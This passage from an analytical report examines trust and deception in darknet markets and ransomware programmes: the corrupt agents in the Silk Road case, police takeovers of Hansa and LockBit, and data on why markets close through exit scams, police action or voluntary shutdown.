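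| September | French Maid | A name that a witness had given investigators | 770 bitcoin, about $98,000 |

The DEA had approved Force's undercover identity, Nob, and the invented official Kevin was part of Nob's cover story. The payments to Nob belonged to the government, but Force put all of the money paid for Kevin's information and most of the 400 bitcoin into a personal account. He wrote in his official report that Ulbricht had never paid for the information.

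Force had no permission to write as French Maid or Death From Above. He signed French Maid's first message "Carl", then sent a second four hours later, apologising and saying that the writer's name was Carla Sophia. Ulbricht still paid French Maid for a name that had supposedly come from Mark Karpelès, the owner of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. The task force had hoped to interview Karpelès but never did, so there was probably no such name. Ulbricht later noted that French Maid had not replied for four days.

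Some of the tips Ulbricht received probably contained real law enforcement information. Gambaryan thought so, partly because Ulbricht's file of them used terms few outsiders would know. A few true details would have made the invented ones more believable.

Death From Above claimed to be a soldier and a friend of Green's who wanted revenge for his death. He threatened to tell police that Dread Pirate Roberts was Anand Athavale, whom the authorities had considered as a suspect. Ulbricht knew the name was wrong and dismissed the threat as "bogus", but he had no way to confirm that Green was dead or that Kevin existed.

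### How the agents were exposed

Force's employers also had trouble checking his work. He told Ulbricht to encrypt his messages but did not give his superiors the keys to read them. The prosecutor repeatedly asked for readable copies, but Force supplied fewer and fewer, so his own reports were the main record of what Nob had sold.

In February 2014 the payments company Venmo told the DEA that Force had used an official subpoena to try to unfreeze his personal account. In April the exchange Bitstamp noticed that he was logging in through Tor. He explained that he didn't want the National Security Agency "looking over my shoulder", which a manager there thought was an odd thing for a federal agent to write. Bitstamp's lawyer then shared the company's suspicions with Bridges, another federal agent. Force resigned within a week, and investigators opened a case against him at about the same time.

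Investigators could now trace the payments on the blockchain. On 4 August 2013, 525 bitcoin had left Ulbricht's Silk Road account in four payments. The payments were combined at one address, and exactly 525 bitcoin reached an exchange account on 27 September. The exchange's records showed that it was Force's personal account. The copied Silk Road server also held an unencrypted message in which Ulbricht confirmed sending that amount.

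The trail to Bridges was less complete. Gambaryan traced 2,430 of the stolen bitcoins, about an eighth of the total, to an account at Mt. Gox. Bridges had set up a company less than three weeks after the theft, and its investment account received nine transfers from Mt. Gox, each just under $100,000, for a total of about $820,000. The stolen bitcoin had been worth less than that in January, but the price had since risen several times over. Two days after the last transfer, Bridges swore a statement in support of seizing $2.1 million from Mt. Gox.

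Force and Bridges both pleaded guilty to money laundering and obstruction of justice, and Force also pleaded guilty to extortion. In late 2015, Force received 78 months in prison and Bridges received 71.

### Which plots reached a court

The Maryland grand jury indicted Ulbricht on 1 October 2013, the day of his arrest. It charged him with a drug conspiracy, attempting to murder a witness, and using interstate commerce facilities for murder-for-hire. Both murder counts concerned only Green. They carried maximum sentences of 30 and 10 years, according to the Department of Justice.

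New York prosecutors did not charge Ulbricht over any of the six murder plots. They showed the jury evidence of the five killings he had ordered from Redandwhite, as acts that furthered the drug and other conspiracies he was on trial for. They left out the Green plot because Force had been involved in it.

The jurors therefore never had to decide whether Ulbricht had ordered a murder. At sentencing, Judge Forrest found it more likely than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard) that he had commissioned all five murders and expected the killers to carry them out.

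The finding did not change the sentence that the federal guidelines recommended. The guidelines recommend life at offence level 43, the top of their scale. Ulbricht's drug crimes alone put him at 48, and directing violence added two more levels. But the finding helped justify the sentence on appeal, where Lynch wrote that life for selling drugs alone "would give pause" and that the attempted murders "significantly justified" it.

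In July 2018 the US Attorney for Maryland, Robert Hur, asked to drop the remaining indictment against Ulbricht. According to Reason's *Ross Ulbricht's Murder-for-Hire Charges Dropped by U.S. Attorney*, Hur cited Ulbricht's New York conviction and life sentence, so the request was not an admission that the evidence was false. The charges were dismissed "with prejudice", so prosecutors can never bring them again. No murder charge remained when Ulbricht was pardoned in 2025.

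### What Ulbricht's defenders argue

*Smeared With False Allegations of Murder-for-Hire*, published by the campaign for Ulbricht's release, objects that he received a life sentence partly for crimes no jury had convicted him of. Several legal organisations made the same complaint when he petitioned the Supreme Court. Lynch replied that a judge may consider uncharged conduct as long as it doesn't raise the minimum or maximum sentence the law allows, here 20 years and life. The same appeals court still cited this rule in 2025, according to Syfert's *United States v. Ulbricht*. Lynch's reply settles what the law was but doesn't address the complaint that it is unfair.

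The campaign also disputes that Ulbricht wrote the messages, since several people may have used the Dread Pirate Roberts account. Roberts and an administrator had agreed on a response that would prove Roberts's identity, and Ulbricht's lawyers wanted to tell the jury about a chat in which Roberts at first failed to give it. But Roberts identified himself properly later in the same chat. At sentencing, the defence said that Ulbricht had only fantasised about the murders, which is hard to reconcile with someone else having ordered them. On appeal, he did not challenge the finding that he had commissioned the murders.

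Ulbricht's defenders have a better argument about Force and Bridges. The campaign claims that the two agents could take over any account and rewrite any message. Green, who supports Ulbricht, doubts that Ulbricht tried to have him killed, and said in 2018 that old posts under his own name contained things he had not written. Green cannot know who was typing as Dread Pirate Roberts. But if someone did tamper with the site's records, that would weaken the case about Green most, because Force handled so much of it.

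Gambaryan notes that Green's login did not give full control of the server, and Lynch found nothing to suggest that either agent could have manipulated Ulbricht's communications or planted files on his laptop. The remark to Redandwhite about an $80,000 killing is further evidence of the Green plot. It matches the price Nob had charged, and it comes from evidence that prosecutors used in New York after removing what they knew Force had touched. Ulbricht probably ordered Green's death, but no court tested that evidence at trial.

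His lawyers also complained that they learned of the investigation into Force only about six weeks before the trial, and of Bridges's corruption only after it. The *Appeal Defense Reply Brief* (2016) argued that the corruption was directly relevant to the defence. Lynch called the agents' conduct "shocking" but found that none of the trial evidence depended on the agents. The prosecution did not know that Force had been Death From Above until the defence tried to use messages sent under that name during the trial.

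Finally, the defenders stress that nobody died. Lynch answered that Ulbricht had wanted the murders, paid for them and believed that they had happened.

### Buying what you cannot check

Ulbricht could not be sure who was using a trusted account, because its reputation belonged to the handle and anyone with the password could use it. *I helped catch Silk Road boss Ross Ulbricht* describes how the Homeland Security agent Der-Yeghiayan took over the account of a popular seller of plastic skulls. He used it to befriend a moderator called Scout and got her home address by offering to send her a free skull. After she agreed to cooperate, he read more than 3,000 chats to learn her writing style, including her habit of writing "NOT" in capitals. When Ulbricht promoted her to administrator, the agent received the new account.

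Ulbricht also assumed that anything done from an account was done by its owner. The logs linked Green's account, Flush, to the theft, but by then several agents had his login. An employer who met his staff could have questioned Green in person, but Ulbricht had to rely on messages, and he believed the ones from Number13.

Photographs did little to help him check whether a killing had happened, because a swindler can stage them. If 10 per cent of the people offering murder for hire meant it, and all of them and 80 per cent of the swindlers could produce a convincing photograph, receiving one would raise the chance that the killing was real from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

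Ulbricht paid redandwhite $500,000 in advance for more killings, although his main evidence that redandwhite could carry them out was one earlier killing he could not confirm. Even escrow, which his own market offered, would have given him little protection, because he would have released the money as soon as he saw a convincing photograph.

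## Police takeovers that turned members against each other

At Silk Road, federal agents took over the accounts of a few moderators to get close to the owner. In 2017 Dutch police took over an entire darknet market, Hansa. In 2024 an international police operation took over the systems of LockBit, then the largest ransomware programme.

When police close a market, its users usually find another one. If police secretly take it over instead, they can record people who think they are dealing with other criminals. Once police reveal what they did, those people have reason to doubt every other market and partner they use. Moving to a new market also becomes risky, because police may be running that one too. For example, if police secretly controlled 5 per cent of the markets a seller might join, a seller who moved through five markets would have about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of having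 joined at least one run by police.

### How Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days

*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) reports that the Hansa operation began with a tip about the location of the market's server. A year-long investigation led to the arrest of the administrators in Germany. Police copied the market's servers in Lithuania and ran the site themselves for 27 days without arousing suspicion. They also switched off the encryption of personal messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses.

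AlphaBay went offline on 4 or 5 July 2017, about 12 days after Dutch police took control of Hansa. The FBI had closed AlphaBay but did not announce it, so users could not tell whether police had seized the site or its operators had run off with the money. Many moved to Hansa, which the Dutch police were still running.

On 20 July the Dutch police shut Hansa down and announced that they had been running it. The same day, the FBI admitted that it had closed AlphaBay. IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost* reports that authorities passed the delivery addresses for many orders to Europol.

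The plan depended on this order, because AlphaBay's users would have had no reason to go to Hansa if the Dutch police had announced their takeover first. The drawback was that police ran a working drug market for almost a month. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an early report on the operation by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, left it to the courts to decide whether that was legal.

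### What the sellers did next

Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for the displaced sellers on Dream Market, which became the largest market after the two closures. They had been copying its forum daily since 2014. New registrations rose from about 20 a day to more than 60 in July 2017.

They then used Grams, a search engine that connected accounts on different markets by username or PGP key, to look up all 220 sellers who joined between 1 July and 1 September. Half had previously sold on AlphaBay but not Hansa, 8 per cent on both, and 2 per cent on Hansa alone. The researchers found no history for the other 40 per cent. (The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40 per cent, but that doesn't fit its count of 131 sellers with a history.) Most of those 131 kept both their name and their key, but 20 per cent changed the key, 8 per cent changed the name, and 6 per cent changed both but left some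 other trace.

The timing suggests that the Hansa announcement frightened people more than AlphaBay's disappearance did. Sellers from AlphaBay started arriving as soon as it closed. According to the early report, no seller registered on 22 or 23 July, just after the police revealed that they had run Hansa. Sellers from Hansa then almost stopped arriving, while the number of sellers without a history kept growing.

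Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these newcomers were experienced sellers who had abandoned their reputations to start again. A handful had clearly tried this but could still be linked to their old identities, for instance because they registered a new PGP key with an old email address, and others may have succeeded.

This is plausible, but the study can't distinguish a frightened veteran from a genuine beginner. It also doesn't report what share of Dream Market's new sellers had no history before July, so 40 per cent may not have been unusual. Few sellers would have come from Hansa anyway, because it was a small market. Sellers who quit altogether are missing from the data.

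The figures for changed identities are also inconsistent. In the early report, about 54 of 117 sellers with a history (46 per cent) had changed their name or key. In the later paper, it was about 45 of 131 (34 per cent). The number fell even though the sample had grown, so the researchers must have reclassified or dropped some sellers.

Other evidence points to fear among users. *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) studied discussions on two Reddit forums and found that the AlphaBay and Hansa operation had more impact than Operation Hyperion, an earlier police campaign. An analyst quoted by IBTimes UK reported rumours that police controlled Dream Market too, though it was gaining users three times as fast as before. Later research by the security company Trend Micro found widespread worry about police surveillance and exit scams,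 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web*. In response, someone set up a site called DarkNet Trust to verify sellers.

### The takeover of LockBit

In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) announced that it had infiltrated LockBit's network and taken control of its services, including its leak site. The FBI and police from about ten other countries took part in the operation, called Cronos. The NCA also published affiliates' usernames, which showed them that police had their records.

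Police used the seized data to check LockBit's promises to victims. LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. A British official went further, saying LockBit never deleted it. The agency also found many cases in which victims paid for decryption tools that did not work, then got no help from LockBit or the affiliate.

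LockBit had also misled the public about how it disciplined affiliates. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's operator, LockBitSupp, apologised and said the attacker had "violated our rules" and was no longer in the programme. But the affiliate remained active until the takeover, built 127 more attacks and received several ransoms.

Affiliates needed victims to believe that paying would work, and the NCA was giving victims good reasons to doubt it. Affiliates may not have cared that their operator, LockBitSupp, had lied about a hospital, but they could lose money from victims' doubts even if they still trusted him.

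LockBitSupp had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. On 7 May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old Russian from Voronezh, as LockBit's leader. An American grand jury charged him with 26 counts, and prosecutors accused him of extorting at least $100 million, as Krebs on Security (2024) reported. The United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, but he is still free.

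Sanctions can also hurt a group financially, apart from any distrust they cause. They make it legally risky for victims to pay LockBit, and fear of sanctions may have cut Conti's income in the same way.

### What the affiliate counts show

The NCA identified 194 people who had used LockBit's services up to February 2024:

| What they had done | Affiliates |
|---|---|
| Identified as using LockBit | 194 |
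| Built at least one attack | 148 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 |
| Negotiated but apparently never received a ransom | 39 |
| Apparently received at least one ransom (119 − 39) | 80 |

Up to 114 affiliates, or 59 per cent, therefore paid to join, exposed themselves to prosecution and earned nothing. They had little reason to be loyal to LockBit, though they may also have known little that could hurt it.

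By May the NCA counted 69 active affiliates. The difference of 125 from the earlier count of 194 doesn't show how many people the takeover drove away, because the 194 were everyone identified up to February, including those who had already left or never attacked anyone, while the 69 were active in a period of less than three months. The agency doesn't give the number active in the three months before the takeover, which would be the right comparison. That 69 people still used a programme police had just infiltrated suggests that many affiliates were hard to frighten, or that LockBit quickly recruited new ones.

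The figures for attacks are somewhat better evidence. Affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims began some negotiation. After the takeover, average monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73 per cent, and the remaining attackers seemed less skilled. These before-and-after figures are comparable, but they cover only one country and a short period. The loss of LockBit's servers, rather than distrust, could also have caused the fall. LockBit's new leak site was not a useful measure of the change because it listed old victims and attacks that used other groups' ransomware.

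### The hack of LockBit's panel

In May 2025 someone who claimed to be from Prague hacked LockBit again and published the database behind its management panel, the site where affiliates built ransomware and talked to victims. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses the data, which runs from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. LockBit had stored its users' passwords unencrypted, and some were as easy to guess as "Lockbit123".

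The panel had 75 users. LockBit had labelled 62 of them "newbie", 5 "verified", 4 "pentester" and 1 "scammer". At least seven usernames resembled those of affiliates from before the takeover. LockBit appears to have replaced most of its experienced partners with beginners, but the leak may exaggerate the change. Returning affiliates could have chosen new names, as some Hansa sellers probably did. The database also covered a cheap entry-level programme that cost $777 to join, so better affiliates may have worked elsewhere.

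Castaño and colleagues studied 51 negotiations with victims. They used a language model to group the attackers' messages by meaning, kept 20 of the 24 groups, and traced which kinds of message tended to follow others. The attackers mostly used the same tactics, such as decrypting a few files for free, haggling over the price and threatening to publish data. They often searched the stolen files for insurance contracts or bank statements to work out what the victim could pay. An operator can replace affiliates more easily if they follow a common script.

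After the takeover, some affiliates joined LockBit from other groups. One victim was confused because RansomHub, another ransomware gang, had attacked it. The affiliate explained that he had moved to LockBit and brought the victim's data with him.

In two cases the victims were Russian or spoke Russian, and LockBit's boss offered them free decryption. He blamed the attacks on an infiltrator, and in one case said someone had altered the key by hand to prevent decryption. He may have feared infiltrators after Operation Cronos, but blaming one was also a convenient excuse. The free decryption tools apparently didn't work.

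Nineteen bitcoin addresses from the chats had received 6.77 bitcoin, or about $700,000 at the exchange rate the study uses elsewhere. In 16 cases, 19 to 20 per cent went in a single payment to an address in LockBit's database. The rest went elsewhere, probably to the affiliate. If so, LockBit was still dividing the money as it had promised, and its affiliates had no obvious reason to fear it would steal their share.

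The chats probably show only a minority of the ransoms. Three other addresses in the database received about 4.3 bitcoin from unknown senders. If that was also LockBit's 20 per cent share, the ransoms totalled about 21 bitcoin. Adding these would bring the total to roughly $3 million over four to five months. Before the takeover, LockBit's affiliates and operator had collected an estimated $2.3 million a month. This rough comparison agrees with a Chainalysis estimate, cited in the study, that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80 per cent in 2024.

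### Does distrust do more lasting harm than arrests?

LockBit looks like the best example of a group that police ruined without arresting its leader. Before the takeover, it accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of victims posted on leak sites, according to Check Point Research. It relaunched in September 2025 and posted 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, less than 8 per cent of the total. More than half of the 163 appeared in January, possibly because affiliates had saved up access to networks before the relaunch or because LockBit was inflating its numbers again.

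LockBit's recovery didn't last. Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* that the group posted fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and left the top ten in the third. The table's quarterly figures come from Check Point Research and its monthly figures from CYFIRMA's *TRACKING RANSOMWARE* (2026). The two companies may count victims differently.

| Period | LockBit | Qilin | The Gentlemen |
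|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | 163 | 338 | 166 |
| July 2026 | 14 | 128 | 162 |
| August 2026 | 18 | 150 | 95 |
| July to September 2026 | Outside the top ten | 366 | 339 |

Distrust is only one possible reason for this decline. Police also seized LockBit's servers and arrested several people, and governments sanctioned its leader. Researchers quoted in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggest that affiliates who moved to other programmes may have formed new partnerships and seen no reason to return. LockBit paid affiliates 80 per cent of a ransom while The Gentlemen offered 90, so an affiliate could prefer The Gentlemen without distrusting LockBit.

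The damage did not spread to ransomware as a whole. Gangs posted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 under 117 brands, 42 of them new. Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, reports that the security company Nord Security argues that police action against LockBit, ALPHV and RansomHub reduced attacks during 2025 and that the market has since recovered. Even a temporary reduction is doubtful, because Check Point Research counted an average of 535 victims a month in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about 420 in mid-2024.

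People who leave a damaged programme take their skills with them. Hastalamuerte, the founder of The Gentlemen, had worked with LockBit and two other programmes before he joined Qilin. A police operation that weakens one operator can therefore drive experienced affiliates to his competitors.

Operation Cronos is also hard to compare with arrests because it included arrests as well as a takeover. AlphaBay is closer to a case of arrest and closure without an announced infiltration, and many of its sellers soon reappeared on Dream Market under their old names. Sellers seem to have been more cautious after the Hansa announcement, but the study followed them for only six weeks. ShinyHunters was publishing victims again eight weeks after Rey's detention. LockBit had also opened a new leak site within three months of the police takeover, so a quick return is a poor guide to lasting harm. LockBit's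 failure to regain its old share of attacks in more than two years is better evidence that the takeover did lasting damage, but it doesn't show that distrust was the cause.

Exposure alone does not always destroy a group. The Gentlemen carried out 300 attacks in a three-month period, more than any other gang, in the same year that its chats leaked and Krebs named its alleged administrator, according to *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (Palmer, 2026). It fell behind Qilin in August but overtook it again in September. Unlike LockBit's affiliates, its partners had not learned of a police takeover of their programme.

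## How long darknet markets last and why they close

Most darknet markets close within a year, and police cause only a minority of the closures. More often, the operators shut the site themselves, either completing the outstanding orders first or taking users' money.

Two official estimates of the average lifespan of darknet markets differ by a factor of about two. *Darknet markets ecosystem*, a poster by the EU drugs agency (EMCDDA), gives a mean of just over eight months for 103 markets observed up to mid-2017. *Darknet markets*, by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives one year and four months for 2010 to 2023.

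### Why the averages differ

Later markets may have lasted longer, but the choice of which markets to count could explain the whole gap by itself. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) gives opening and closing dates for 24 closed markets, including the major ones. The 19 that had closed by 20 July 2017, about when the poster's data end, lasted about 16 months on average. That matches the UN figure even though the period is nearly the same as the poster's. The poster's average is lower because it also includes many obscure markets that soon failed. UNODC doesn't list the markets it counted, so it is unclear whether they were mostly large ones.

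Opening dates are uncertain too. ElBahrawy and colleagues date Hansa's opening to March 2014, which would mean it lasted more than three years, but the EMCDDA lists it among the markets that lasted one to two years.

Lifespans also may not be rising everywhere. Marjanov and Hutchings, in *SoK*, reviewed research on markets for stolen data, many of them on the ordinary internet, and found that the markets' lifespans had steadily fallen.

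### Markets that survive a year

Of the 103 markets in the EMCDDA's data, 78 lasted a year or less, 13 lasted one to two years, nine lasted two to three, and three lasted longer. If every market had the same chance of closing each month, whatever its age, the share still open after *t* months would be e^(−*t*/8), assuming a mean lifetime of eight months. The table compares this with the data and with a second model, in which half of all markets close almost immediately and the other half last 16 months on average.

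| Still open after | Markets | Observed share | Same risk for all | Half fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25 | 24% | 22% | 24% |
| Two years | 12 | 12% | 5% | 11% |
| Three years | 3 | 3% | 1% | 5% |

A model with a constant risk of closure predicts first-year survival well but predicts too few long-lived markets. In the data, 24 per cent of markets survived one year, and 48 per cent of those (12 of 25) survived a second. The second model fits the first two years better. It has the same mean lifetime of eight months, which would rise to 16 months if its early failures were left out.

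The good fit doesn't prove that markets come in two types, because a long tail would also appear if markets became safer with age. A market could become safer because its income pays for better security and its reputation becomes worth more to the operator.

Fourteen of the markets were still open when the EMCDDA checked. Seven of these do not appear in any of the longer-lived groups, so the poster must include them among the 78 that did not pass a year, even though they were still open and less than a year old. Of these seven, Wall Street Market passed one year and stayed open until May 2019, while TradeRoute closed in October 2017, just under a year after it opened. Depending on what happened to the other five, between 25 and 30 per cent of all the markets eventually passed one year.

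The markets that were still open also lower the average. If the eight-month mean includes them, the 103 markets had been open for a total of about 824 months, and 89 had closed. With a constant risk of closure, the mean life would be 824 ÷ 89 = 9.3 months. The model would then predict that 27 per cent of markets survive one year and 7 per cent survive two, which is still too low.

### Causes of closure

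Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro's *Dark Ending* lists 21 later closures of major English-language markets, nearly all between late 2019 and May 2022. The three lists overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

| Reported cause | EMCDDA, to mid-2017 | ElBahrawy and colleagues, 2013–2019 | Wang and colleagues, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit scam | 31 (35%) | 11 (46%) | 10 (48%) |
| Voluntary closure | 24 (27%) | 3 (13%) | 6 (29%) |
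| Police | 14 (16%) | 10 (42%) | 5 (24%) |
| Hack | 11 (12%) | Not used | Not used |
| Scam or hack | 2 (2%) | Not used | Not used |
| Unknown | 7 (8%) | Not used | Not used |
| Total | 89 | 24 | 21 |

The figures for ElBahrawy and colleagues come from their table of markets, but their text gives 12 scams and nine raids. Police account for a larger share in the second column probably because they concentrate on large markets. The poster's 14 raids also represent fewer than 14 separate successes, since a single campaign, Operation Onymous, closed nine markets in 2014.

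A darknet market can close without an exit scam or police action. Brett Johnson, a former criminal who built an early cybercrime forum, told Krebs on Security (*Incognito Darknet Market Mass-Extorts Buyers*, 2024) that all darknet markets are exit scams unless police reach them first, but the data don't support this. White House Market stopped accepting new users and orders in 2021, let sellers complete the orders they had, and then closed. Nobody could have forced its operators to do this. Wang and colleagues suggest that such operators might carry their reputation into a new market, which would give them a selfish reason to behave well.

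### How reliable the labels are

An operator who steals the escrow funds can blame hackers. If every closure that the EMCDDA listed as a hack, "scam or hack" or unknown was an exit scam, the number of exit scams would rise from 31 to 51, or 57 per cent of closures.

Police closures can also be mistaken for exit scams. A week after police closed AlphaBay, *‘Exit Scam’ Fears Grow as Drug Market AlphaBay Stays Dark* (Roberts, 2017) still reported suspicions that its operators had stolen the money. According to *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, police now often close a market without announcing it so that they can pursue its sellers. Some of these closures may be recorded as exit scams in the data.

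Monopoly Market, which vanished in December 2021, shows how hard it can be to determine why a market closed. README's *Criminals robbing criminals* used it as an example of criminals cheating each other. But a forum user quoted in DarkOwl's *Disappearance of Darknet Markets Point to Potential Exit Scams or Seizures* pointed out that the administrator had updated the market's software a week earlier, which would have been wasted work if he was about to steal the money. Wang and colleagues attributed the closure to police because the operator of a site that tracks markets claimed that police had seized the servers, though the researchers could not verify the claim. TRM Labs also treats the closure as an unannounced police operation.

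Sources disagree about how Incognito, the market run by Rui-Siang Lin, closed in March 2024. Krebs on Security described the closure as an exit scam combined with blackmail. The market demanded between $100 and $20,000 from sellers, depending on their rank, to remove their information from its records. TRM Labs calls the same event a police seizure. Krebs on Security's version is more convincing, because police would have no reason to extort the sellers.

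The lists share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, kept an archive of market closures that the EMCDDA and ElBahrawy et al. both used. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2022) cites his work for the finding that markets rarely survive more than a year, so it doesn't independently confirm the EMCDDA's result either.

### What an operator can steal

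A market that holds payments in escrow always has several days of its users' money. Suppose each payment stays in escrow for ten days and the market charges a 5 per cent commission. The escrow then equals ten days of sales, so stealing it brings in as much as 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 days of commission, or about six and a half months.

Whatever the size of the market, its operator gains by stealing if he expects to last fewer than 200 more days. An operator who expected to survive for another eight months, the EMCDDA's average, would do only slightly better by staying honest, so bad news about police could easily change his mind. ALPHV's operators faced the same kind of choice with the Change Healthcare ransom, but a market's operator faces it every day.

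The amounts operators take in exit scams vary widely. According to Wang and colleagues, the operators of Empire Market, then the largest market, took about $30 million in bitcoin in August 2020. In 2021, administrators of Aurora Market told an interviewer that greedy operators would run off with three to five million after around five months. Aurora carried out its own exit scam about three months after the interview.

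An operator can increase the amount by delaying withdrawals while continuing to accept deposits. But users watch for this, and they stop depositing.

### What multi-signature payment changes

With multi-signature payment, the operator doesn't control the money alone. In the usual version, the buyer, seller and market each hold one key, and any two keys can release the payment. If the market disappears, the buyer and seller can still complete the deal. If they disagree, the operator can side with one of them.

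Multi-signature payments protect users only partly. An operator who secretly runs a seller's account holds two of the three keys. Users also have to choose the method and handle their keys correctly. Abacus, the largest Western market that accepted bitcoin, offered multi-signature payments but also held deposits in a central wallet, where they were still at risk.

In 2020 Security Magazine reported that five markets met a guide's criteria for using multi-signature to prevent exit scams. Wang and colleagues list one of the five, Dark0de Reborn, as ending in an exit scam in February 2022, two as closed by police and two as shut voluntarily. Nine of the other 16 markets on their list ended in exit scams. The lower rate among the five is what one would expect if multi-signature works, but chance alone would leave them with one scam or none about 18 per cent of the time.

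In *Gatekeeping in Online Markets*, Ceci, Spagnoletti and Prencipe (2025) modelled the survival of 56 markets between October 2013 and March 2018. Markets that controlled who could join survived longer, while those that handed control over transactions to third parties were more likely to fail. Perhaps an operator who has no access to users' money has less reason to keep a market going, or perhaps weaker markets offered this protection to attract users. In either case, a longer-lived market isn't necessarily safer, because a market can close early without its users losing money.

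### Archetyp and Abacus

Archetyp and Abacus disappeared within a month of each other in 2025. Archetyp had been open for more than five years and had about 3,200 sellers, according to *Darknet Trading Platform ‘Archetyp Market’ Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025). In June 2025 police arrested eight people, including its administrator, a German living in Spain, and seized assets worth €7.8 million.

In the weeks before Archetyp closed, users saw maintenance messages and broken links, which moderators did not explain. According to Fares, an analyst for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, users argued about whether police had infiltrated the site or the operators were preparing an exit scam. A police notice on the site settled the question on 16 June. Within hours, sellers were contacting their customers on forums, and many moved to Abacus. Within 48 hours, scammers had opened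 a fake "Archetyp V2".

Abacus had already grown by absorbing users from closed markets. It opened in September 2021 under another name, and by 2024 it had more than 70 per cent of sales on Western markets that accepted bitcoin. Users displaced from Archetyp helped raise Abacus's bitcoin sales to a record $6.3 million in June 2025.

In late June, users began to report that they could not withdraw money. The administrator, Vito, blamed the influx of new users and an attack flooding the site with traffic, but few people believed him. TRM Labs found that average bitcoin deposits fell from $230,000 a day between 1 and 27 June to $13,000 a day between 28 June and 10 July. At the earlier rate, users would have deposited about $2.8 million more over those 13 days. Some may have stopped depositing only because the site was not working, but suspicion probably saved others a lot of money.

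Abacus then vanished. If it held payments for ten days, as in the example above, it would have had about $2.3 million in bitcoin before deposits fell. TRM Labs estimates that two thirds to three quarters of a market's trade is usually in Monero, which would bring the total to roughly $7 to $9 million.

TRM Labs judged that the Abacus market had probably closed in an exit scam, but could not rule out a secret police seizure. The administrator of Dread, the main forum for darknet users, had been in close contact with the Abacus team and did not think police were responsible. UNODC later described the closure simply as an exit scam. The absence of a police notice in July 2025 was weak evidence against a seizure, because police notices about another market, Nemesis, appeared only months after it went offline.

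TRM Labs suggests that Archetyp's fate and the rush of new users frightened the operators of Abacus, who had already made a great deal of money. This would explain why they closed the market, but not why they would steal from its users. Agora and White House Market closed without exit scams while they were leading markets, and by 2025 police had not caught their administrators either.

After Silk Road closed in 2013, its users flooded into two smaller markets, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace. Ormsby recounts in *Darkest Markets* that Black Market Reloaded's operators closed it in an orderly way because they did not want the attention, while Sheep's operators closed it suddenly and took everyone's bitcoin.

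Wang and colleagues tracked six markets weekly until they closed. They concluded that a market is most likely to close when it is highly visible, under attack or growing quickly, and that a decision to stop accepting new sellers is a useful warning. Abacus had the first three signs. But because all six markets closed, the study can't show how often a market survives a surge or an attack.

### Where the users go

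ElBahrawy and colleagues followed bitcoin payments around the 24 closures in their data to find out what happens to users. Chainalysis, where three of the researchers worked, had grouped bitcoin addresses that seemed to belong to the same person. The researchers counted someone as a migrant if they first traded on another existing market after their own had closed.

Total trade across the markets recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three days. The researchers measured recovery with an indicator from stock trading that compares recent averages with longer-term ones, so it shows when a decline reversed more reliably than whether every lost sale came back. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85 per cent of what the researchers would have expected without the closure.

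In the first week after a market closed, an average of 66 per cent of the users who migrated moved to the same market, and only 4 per cent joined more than one. When Russian-language markets are excluded, the most popular destination was the largest remaining market in 41 per cent of cases. Its share of all darknet trade roughly doubled, to 27 per cent, within about six days.

The people who moved were heavier users, with a median trading volume of about $3,900, ten times that of people who did not move. This helps explain how trade could recover after a closure even though many occasional buyers left.

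No one has to organise such a move. Buyers and sellers want to be where the other group is, so both have reason to choose the market that everyone else is likely to choose. Sellers can also take their reputations with them. Archetyp encouraged new arrivals to post a message signed with their old PGP key for this purpose. Some new markets waive joining fees for established sellers, whom they call "refugees", according to Morgenthaler and Childs, researchers at Griffith University in Australia.

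However, when users gather in one market, its operator has more escrow to steal, and the market becomes a better target for police. AlphaBay's users fled to Hansa while Dutch police were running it, and Archetyp's users fled to Abacus about two weeks before withdrawals there began to fail.

Other research has also generally found that closures have a limited effect on trade. A Europol delegate quoted in *Drug Crypto Markets* (2021) said the agency's study of the AlphaBay and Hansa operation had found only a short-lived impact. But *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, which tracked 12 markets through 2019, found signs that closures deterred some people and that others moved elsewhere or sold different drugs.

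Recovery has also become less even, so trade can recover worldwide while Western markets decline. Russian-language markets accounted for more than 97 per cent of the world's darknet drug revenue by 2024, according to TRM Labs, and 42 per cent fewer new markets opened that year than in 2023. Nearly half of the markets launched in 2024 accepted only Monero, so researchers could not use bitcoin payments to follow their users the way ElBahrawy and colleagues did.

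### The markets up to late 2026

Several well-known markets have lasted much longer than either average:

| Market | Opened | Ended | Approximate life | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra (Russian-language) | November 2015 | April 2022 | 6 years 4 months | Police |
| Empire | February 2018 | August 2020 | 2 years 6 months | Exit scam |
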